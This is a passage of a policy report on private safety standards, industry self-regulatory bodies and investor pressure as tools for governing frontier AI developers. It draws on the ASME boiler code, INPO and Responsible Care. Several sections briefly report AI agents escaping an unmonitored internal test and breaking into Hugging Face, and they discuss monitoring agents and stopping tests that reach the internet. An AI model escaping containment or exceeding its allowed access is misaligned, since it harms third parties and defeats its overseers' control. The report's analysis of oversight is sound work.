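S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the seam compared with solid plate, R is the boiler's inside radius and F is a safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers. For example, a new boiler might have an inside radius of 30 inches, half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate. It should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the code allowed it to run at a fifth of that, or about 147 pounds per square inch.

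An inspector could check every number in that formula. The manufacturer also had to fill the finished boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would leak or split in the workshop without killing anybody. Inspectors generally worked for a state or an insurer, and from 1919 a national board of chief inspectors helped make their qualifications uniform.

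Boiler explosions became rare over the following decades, even though working pressures rose several-fold. The code was not the only cause. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting the boilers it insured since 1866, half a century before the code, and Massachusetts had legal rules eight years before it. Meanwhile, engineers replaced riveted seams with welded ones and added better automatic controls, and factories switched to electric motors, which left fewer boilers near workers.

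Comparing states that adopted the code early with those that waited would remove some of these other influences, since better steel was on sale everywhere. But a manufacturer that built to the code for Ohio could sell the same boiler in a state with no boiler law, so the comparison would understate the code's effect. The code and the laws depended on each other. A manufacturer of cheap boilers could ignore the code where no law required it, and few states had the engineers to write such a detailed code on their own. Most plausibly, engineers' knowledge made safe boilers possible, the code put that knowledge in a form inspectors could use, and the law forced manufacturers to comply when they would not otherwise have bothered.

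Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Weil takes as a model for AI, relied less on legislation. William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, went to Chicago around the time of the 1893 World's Fair to examine wiring, and in 1894 he persuaded local fire insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory. UL published lists of products that had passed, and later let manufacturers put its label on them. It also sent inspectors to factories unannounced, which TÜV Rheinland did not do at PIP.

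American federal law has never required the UL mark on most household goods, but local building codes, shops and insurers called for certified equipment, and the mark became nearly a condition of sale. UL's share of the improvement in fire safety is even harder to isolate than ASME's, because circuit breakers, earthed wiring and stricter building codes spread over the same decades. But UL changed what manufacturers had to do before selling a product, and it could refuse its mark to any product that failed.

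Trout and colleagues want advisory bodies to write detailed standards for AI agents on the UL model and to accredit the auditors who check them. They want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to encourage the use of some standards as a minimum condition of cover. They also want governments to recognise effective private standards in official guidance and purchasing rules.

### Three AI standards

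In December 2023, ISO and its sister body, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. The European standards support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. AIUC, the underwriting start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025.

| Standard | Main requirement | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks |
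| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASME boiler code | Limits on materials, design and pressure | The committee | A state's or insurer's inspector |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI | The company | A certification firm |
| European AI standards | Quality and risk management, with technical requirements to follow | Mostly the company, in the drafts | The company itself, for most systems |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and tests for an agent | AIUC and the testers, in part | An outside auditor |

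ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones. Ferrin could meet this clause by deciding that a 1 in 500 yearly chance of a disaster was acceptable and estimating its own chance at 1 in 1,000. It could also define the management system to cover the public chatbot but not research prototypes. The certificate would still have some value, because Ferrin would have to name the people responsible and keep records that an auditor could later use against it. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

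The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the new standard, adapts some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on policy and objectives but ties them to legal compliance. The draft requires providers to write test plans with numerical limits or other criteria for accepting the results, but lets them choose the limits.

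A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is more explicit. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If Ferrin sold software to control an electricity grid, it could set a high limit on the chance of a blackout, document its reasons and satisfy this clause even if the system was dangerous.

Other parts of the draft would make that harder. Ferrin would have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, look for foreseeable misuse and keep checking the system after release. An authority could also argue that the chosen limit broke the Act. But once the Commission had listed the finished standard, the authority would have to overcome the presumption that Ferrin had complied.

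The drafts reasonably leave the limit open, because a single number could hardly suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. ASME's committee, by contrast, was covering one kind of machine that failed in a few well-understood ways.

The European standards could reach some systems that a developer never sells. The draft standard on quality management covers systems that a provider puts into service in the EU for its own use. An internal agent that screened job applicants in Dublin might therefore qualify as high-risk, but a prototype undergoing security tests in California, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, almost certainly would not.

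AIUC-1 deals with misuse more directly. One clause in its 2025 version calls for companies to implement or document safeguards against using an agent to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outside testers also attack the agent to see how it fails, so paperwork alone should not be enough for a certificate. But a customer-service agent built on Ferrin's model could pass because it has good filters and few tools, while the same model remained dangerous inside Ferrin with the filters off. The certificate covers only the agent, and testing another company's agent can't show much about how Ferrin tests its next model.

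### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards are the best available way to govern AI, though not an ideal one. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to enforce, but they think no institution can be all of these at once. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and the people who understand a technology best often have a financial interest in it. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and warn against rejecting standards for falling short of an unattainable ideal.

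Standards bodies claim four advantages. They can draw on engineers who work with the technology, revise a text faster than a legislature can amend a law, and produce rules that companies can use in many countries. The fourth is competition. Wi-Fi's greater range and speed made it the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, a role many people had expected Bluetooth to fill. Standards bodies also compete for members. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

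A bad government standard, by contrast, binds everybody. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, an American encryption system of the 1990s that would have given the police access to private messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government dropped it within a few years. The flaws did limited damage because nobody had to use the chip, which suggests that a bad standard does less harm when it is voluntary.

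The Wi-Fi example is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Anyone who bought a wireless device could notice that it was slow or lost its connection, and could choose a better one. An AI developer's customers can't tell whether a standard has made a disaster less likely, and most of the victims would have no dealings with either the developer or its customers. Competition between standards could then favour the one that is cheapest to meet, and developers that can leave a standards body because it is slow can also leave one because it is strict.

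Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that companies may ignore voluntary standards or capture the committees that write them, but they believe careful institutional design and government support can control these problems. They also distinguish standards from the vague ethical principles that many AI companies have endorsed, because a standard turns a principle into something an outsider can verify. The boiler code did this, but a standard does it only partly if an outsider can verify that Ferrin set a limit but not that the limit was reasonable. Mueller and Yoo note that ISO's AI standards have so far mostly covered management and terminology.

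### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the most detailed public attempt to find out who writes the European standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the members' names, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attends. The campaign group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21.

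Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, and the two groups together made up 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, and nearly a quarter worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

Members who advertise their committee work online may not be typical, and consultants have more reason than most to advertise it. But the Commission also accepts that industry has a majority. It told the group that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society is better represented in this work than in standards for other safety laws.

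Members' affiliations are also a poor guide to how decisions are made. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's delegation. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who backed the same position and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts from a blank page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. The company then has less to change if the standard stays close to that policy.

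None of this proves that companies weakened a particular clause. The consumer body ANEC worked on the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A committee of independent scientists might also have declined to set a single level of acceptable risk for every use of AI. Evidence of capture would have to come from the successive drafts and the comments on them, which could show who asked to remove a requirement and whether they gave a technical reason.

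A company can misuse a standard without holding a majority on the committee responsible for it. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel was selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code. He and the chairman helped to prepare an enquiry to ASME about such devices, and the chairman then drafted the reply, which suggested that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law in 1982. The boiler code is one of the most successful safety standards, so a good record on accidents doesn't rule out capture.

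The Commission has limited means of detecting such behaviour in JTC 21. Seven of its officials follow the work as observers without votes. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission reviews each finished standard and can refuse to list it, so it has more power over the result than over the drafting.

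That inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a 25 November finding of no maladministration. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), also from the Ombudsman's office, reported that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho had still asked the Commission for more openness.

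Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the European Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make an accountable institution responsible for value judgements such as how much bias to tolerate. The Commission would still need industry's technical knowledge, and companies could lobby it instead of standards committees.

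### Missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. Most rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

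CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to list it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still under development in October, including the one on risk management, which CEN and CENELEC had sent out for comment in May. A provider can therefore use a harmonised standard to show that its quality system complies, but not yet that its product is accurate or secure.

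Frontier developers face a longer wait for standards. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, and by October the Commission had not yet requested standards to support those rules. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that developers might lack the legal certainty of a standard until at least 2030.

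The average European standard takes six years, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even four years is long for AI. If the length of tasks that coding agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double twelve times in that period, growing about 4,000-fold. This calculation is not a forecast, but a committee that began work today would have to write for systems it had never seen.

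These delays weaken the claim that private bodies are quick, though JTC 21 is an imperfect test because its private members are working to a government's request and must match the wording of a law. AIUC can revise AIUC-1 much faster because it alone controls the text. But it has a commercial interest in the result, and it doesn't have to answer objections from trade unions or 34 national standards bodies.

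A late standard would matter less if the law took effect without it. In Europe, legislators left the technical details to the standards committee, then postponed the law when the committee was late. Companies that preferred weak rules could benefit from the delay, whether or not they had caused it.

### Measuring the risk of a catastrophe

A faster and more balanced committee would still have to decide what to measure. Boiler inspectors measured the thickness of a plate rather than the chance of an explosion, and this worked because engineers knew how thickness affected the pressure at which a boiler would burst. An AI auditor can measure the share of agent runs that a developer monitors, but nobody knows how much raising that share from 90 to 99 per cent would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

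Test scores have a similar weakness because they depend on how the test is run. Suppose a committee forbade the release of any model that solved more than half of a set of hacking problems. One laboratory might give the model an hour and basic tools, while another gave it a week and a team of other agents, and the same model could stay under the limit at the first and exceed it at the second. A detailed test standard could specify the time and tools, as Mueller and Yoo suggest when they list evaluation procedures among the best uses of AI standards. But it could not establish that half was the right limit, or that the model had performed as well as it could.

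There is also no proven equivalent of the water test. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test that OpenAI had meant to contain.

For now, a standard could specify precautions that an auditor can count. It might require a developer to monitor every agent in an internal security test and to stop the test if an agent reaches the open internet. OpenAI would have failed both requirements in the weeks before the break-in, if the standard had covered unreleased prototypes. Rules like these are based on past accidents, and the boiler code drew on decades of burst boilers. A committee on frontier AI would have fewer cases to study, and California alleges that OpenAI has kept most of its cases from the public.

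## Running a safety body owned by the industry

A committee writing rules for frontier AI needs to know about escapes and near misses that developers prefer to keep private. Developers might be more willing to report them to a body they own and pay for, and to let it inspect them all. They have a selfish reason to found one, because an accident at one company can lead to stricter laws and lost customers for the others. American nuclear operators founded such a body in 1979 and still run it. American chemical manufacturers began a looser arrangement in 1988, and researchers have measured its effects on pollution and accidents.

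### What rivals gain by inspecting one another

Suppose a serious accident at one of five developers would cost that developer $10 billion, and each of the other four $2 billion in lost sales and new regulation. A safeguard costs $150 million a year and lowers a developer's yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. On average, it saves the developer that buys it $100 million a year, so nobody buys it alone. But it also saves each of the others $20 million. If all five buy it, each saves $180 million a year, which is $30 million more than it pays.

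Each developer would do even better by leaving the safeguard to the other four, because their precautions would save it $80 million and it would spend nothing. The five therefore need a way to check on each other and a penalty of more than $50 million for any developer that cheats.

Such a body exists to protect its members and protects outsiders only incidentally. If the same accident did $100 billion of damage to outsiders, each developer's safeguard would save those outsiders $1 billion a year, but the members would reject any version that cost them more than $180 million each.

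The founders have to decide who may join. A body of only careful companies is easier to run, but a careless company outside it can still damage the whole industry's reputation. The founders also have to choose between trusting members' own reports and sending inspectors. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it keeps customers and possible victims from learning which company is dangerous.

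Punishing a member is awkward when the members own the body. The body can embarrass a poor performer in front of its peers or expel it. An expelled company can keep operating with nobody inspecting it, so the threat of expulsion works only if the company would also lose something else, such as its insurance.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made a similar mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

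The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, as a panel set up by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The title of the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the operators' position. The public and the regulator would blame all of them for the next accident, whoever caused it.

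An INPO team typically spends about two weeks at a plant, watching crews at work and handling simulated emergencies. If the inspectors find a serious weakness, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant to correct it. Between visits, every plant reports the same types of data, so a manager can compare one reactor with the rest of the industry. Around 2010, INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It has about 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry, according to an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

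INPO also gives each plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives everyone's latest ratings, by name. The public never saw the ratings, but executives whose plants had bad ratings had to face peers whose own companies would suffer if one of those plants had an accident.

A bad rating also raises the premium an operator pays to the industry's mutual insurer, which covers only INPO members. An expelled operator would therefore have to find other insurance. It would also have to explain the expulsion to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant.

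Embarrassment did not always work without the regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant closed and losing money, INPO's president took his criticisms to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

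INPO and the NRC have since divided some of the work. INPO accredits training programmes, which helps operators meet an NRC rule, and the NRC checks the accreditation process every year. Five people, at least three of them from outside the electricity companies, decide whether to renew each accreditation. Most of INPO's other work goes beyond what the law requires. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

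### How much credit INPO deserves

Rees calls the result a transformation of nuclear safety. American reactors ran at less than 60 per cent of their capacity around 1980 and have run at about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, partly because unexpected shutdowns became much rarer. They have not had a second accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, put more inspectors at plants and required better operator training. Later, many plants passed to companies that specialised in running reactors and sold their power at market prices. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent. INPO's own effect is also hard to isolate because every company that ran a reactor was a member, which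 leaves no non-members for comparison.

INPO also missed a serious danger at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

Others objected to the secrecy. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group linked to Public Citizen, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. INPO argued that publication would make plant staff less candid. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep the reports private. INPO's argument is plausible, but the secrecy means that people living near a plant have to trust that it has become safer without seeing the reports.

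A comparison with the oil industry supports Rees. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for the industry and wrote its safety standards, whereas INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, that the institute's standards had sunk to a level almost every company could easily meet. The Interior Department relied on those standards for its own rules, so the low standards weakened federal regulation too.

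From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in culture and regulation. It wanted an industry safety body, but its co-chairman Bill Reilly said this should supplement strong federal regulation.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Chemical manufacturers everywhere faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. Canadian manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1988.

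Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling dangerous processes and preparing for emergencies. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association, unlike INPO, had no insurer that would charge poor performers more. It did not require outside certification until the 2000s.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared each plant with others of its size and type, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, adjusted for toxicity. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

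That comparison can't rule out that members would have improved slowly anyway, because they differed from non-members to begin with. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by using information about a company's other plants to predict whether it would take part. They estimated that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at the plants they studied was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase equals nearly four years of that decline.

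Yet *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year by the same two researchers, found that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or roughly 70 per cent.

Both findings can hold because an explosion costs the plant's owner far more than daily emissions do. Say a better valve costs $1 million and removes a 10 per cent chance of a $20 million explosion. The valve saves the owner $2 million on average, so the owner only needs to learn about it, from a code or an engineer at another company. A filter that costs $1 million and spares the neighbours $5 million of illness saves the owner nothing, so advice won't persuade the owner to buy it. If membership makes the neighbours more trusting, the owner may feel even less pressure to buy it.

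The accident finding is encouraging for AI, but most of the accidents in the data were ordinary ones. At Bhopal, much of the harm fell on people outside the company, as it does with emissions.

The threat of expulsion may affect which companies join as well as how members behave. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes. They found that it attracted more polluting companies, with some evidence of the opposite elsewhere. They suggested that a credible threat of expulsion discourages companies that would join only for the reputation.

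### From the Frontier Model Forum to a standards authority

In July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body to develop good safety practices and promote research (CNN, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year. To join, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

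This deals with the problem that let the Davis-Besse mistake happen again at Three Mile Island. But the forum does not rate its members or send inspectors into their offices, so in this respect it is more like early Responsible Care than INPO. OpenAI had been a member for three years when its agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI had not monitored.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Industry would fund it and the federal government would supervise it. Reviews of new models would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that would have the power, from the start, to block a release. Kahn (2026)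 wrote that support for the FINRA idea was growing that month.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a joint body (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been going on for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

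Later that month, the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order lacked support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's Chinese account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

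The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should keep their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI centre, which some members thought had too few resources.

| | INPO | Early Responsible Care | Planned AI authority |
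| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Every American nuclear operator | Members of one trade association | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first |
| Who checks | INPO's inspectors | The company itself | Outside testers and certified auditors |
| Who sees the results | Other chief executives and the insurer | Mainly the company and the association | Not announced |
| Penalty for failure | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a possible closure by the NRC | Very little | Not announced |

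The working group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both know the subject well, but METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, would find it harder to criticise an authority that its founder advised.

### What nuclear operators had that AI developers lack

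In 1979 American electricity companies mostly served their own regions at regulated prices, so an operator could show its weaknesses to an engineer from another state without losing customers. A frontier AI developer inspected by its competitors' staff would be showing its unreleased models to the companies most eager to copy them. The authority could hire its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from members, but anyone qualified may have worked for one member or hope to work for another.

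Competition also weakens developers' incentive to police one another. In the example with five developers, suppose an accident at one sends $1 billion of business to each of its four rivals. Each rival's net loss falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, and a safeguard at one developer saves each of the others only $10 million a year. If all five buy the safeguard, each saves $140 million and pays $150 million, so the group no longer has a reason to require it. The Hugging Face break-in frightened the whole industry, but a customer worried about OpenAI could still move to Anthropic or Google.

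Nuclear operators also knew roughly what a well-run plant looked like. INPO could count unexpected shutdowns, and its early leaders brought demanding habits from the Navy's nuclear submarines. Nobody knows as well what a safe AI developer looks like, and developers would release several generations of models between visits if inspectors came every two years.

Federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI authority would have FINRA's structure but none of that legal backing. Congress has not given any agency the power to inspect an AI developer's internal work and shut it down, as the NRC can with a nuclear plant, and no insurer requires developers to join the authority in order to get cover.

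INPO's experience may soon show how much its effectiveness depends on the regulator. Participants in a February 2026 discussion at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. If operators stopped fearing the NRC, INPO would still have its inspectors, ratings and meetings. Any decline in plant performance would then suggest that these had needed the threat of closure to work.

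### Antitrust law

Some of the authority's possible tasks are more likely than others to break competition law. Sharing accident reports is fairly easy to defend, because companies can still compete on price and quality. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because cartels also hold back products to raise their profits. Using a standard to shut out a rival can be illegal too, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost an antitrust case to Hydrolevel over this.

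Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled, in effect, that a profession can't decide for itself that competition is dangerous.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July 2026 for AI developers that share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the exemption would help with incident reports but not with an agreement to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

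Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate releases, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several recommended the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. The three developers could request a letter now for incident reporting and inspections, and leave any agreement on pace to Congress or a regulator.

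### Developers outside the club

The working group did not expect the authority to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though it might later if their models became capable enough. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a cartel under the guise of safety.

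Outsiders can make membership unprofitable even for careful companies. In the original example, before any customers switch, each developer pays $150 million for the safeguard and saves $180 million if all five buy it. If one stays out, the other four still save $160 million each. If two stay out, the remaining three save only $140 million each and would do better to drop the safeguard.

INPO has started to face the same problem. Camacho reported that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, though the reactor developer TerraPower has joined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Place told Gallier that the newcomers want to protect their designs, and that INPO is drafting confidentiality agreements so that it can talk to them. Unlike INPO's original members, these start-ups compete for customers and investors,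 much as AI developers do.

A law could require every frontier developer to join the AI authority, as brokers must join FINRA. That would bring in Meta and remove the advantage of staying out. But unless the government also supervised the authority, three of Meta's competitors would have a say in when Meta could release a model.

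## Using shares, votes and capital to influence AI companies

Meta's shareholders can vote on what the company does, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61 per cent of the votes, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Meta has dual-class shares, which give some holders a share of the votes much larger than their ownership stake. An outsider can own billions of dollars of shares in such a company and still lose every vote. Investors can press a company in other ways, most of which work best when it needs money.

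### From the first loan to the last share

Suppose Larkfield, an invented pension fund, wants AI developers to monitor their agents in every internal test. It owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. It is also thinking of investing in Ferrin, the invented developer, which is still private.

Larkfield has the most power over Ferrin before it lends any money. It can make monitoring a condition of the loan, with a right to inspect the records and to demand early repayment if the monitoring stops. Ferrin will accept this only if it can't easily borrow elsewhere without the condition. Alphabet doesn't need such a loan, because its operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but it has committed to spending roughly $900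 billion over many years, nearly all on computing, so it will probably need outside money again.

Some of Anthropic's financing already has conditions. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached certain milestones. The conditions Zinner describes concern matters such as chips and unpaid rent, and none concerns safety.

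Conditions on investment can change an AI developer substantially. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. It had already wanted to restructure, so SoftBank's condition was not the only cause. The condition was also meant to benefit investors. Larkfield could attach a safety condition in the same way, but it might lose the deal to a less demanding investor.

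Once Larkfield owns shares, it can ask for a private meeting with managers, who may discuss plans they would never publish and can make concessions without a public defeat. Ferrin has good reason to listen if it wants more of Larkfield's money next year, while Alphabet has much less reason to.

Private talks with companies have become riskier for the largest investors. Anyone with more than 5 per cent of a listed American company's voting shares must file a long disclosure form, though passive investors can qualify for a short one. In February 2025 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, cast doubt on whether investors that engage with management still qualify for the short form. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) reports that many passive investors changed how they deal with companies as a result.

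If talking fails, Larkfield can file a resolution for other shareholders to vote on. At a listed company, an investor needs only $2,000 of shares to do this if it has held them for three years. But most resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote. The founders of Alphabet and Anthropic can defeat any resolution by themselves. Ferrin has no public ballot, so Larkfield would have only the rights it negotiated when it invested.

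Larkfield could instead vote against directors it considers careless. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the founders' support guarantees a majority. In June 2026 John Hennessy, who chairs the committee responsible for governance, won 85 per cent of the vote and stayed on the board. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that his support among outside shareholders was only about 54 per cent.

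Replacing directors would do more, because a director sees internal documents and helps to choose the chief executive. Larkfield can't do this at Alphabet or Anthropic without the support of the people who already control them. It might do better at Ferrin, where a large enough investor can demand a board seat as a condition of investing.

Finally, Larkfield can sell its shares, but it then loses its vote, perhaps to a buyer who doesn't care about monitoring. The company loses no money, because another investor pays for the shares. Selling a stake in Ferrin would also be difficult, since private companies often restrict who may buy their shares.

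### The 2026 votes on AI

Shareholders voted on more than ten AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, and all of them failed. This table gives nine of the results.

| Company | Request | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Report on how data centres and AI affect its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% |
| Meta | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% |
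| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Climate disclosure covering data centres' demand for power | 7.3% |
| Meta | Report on data centres and emissions targets | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% |
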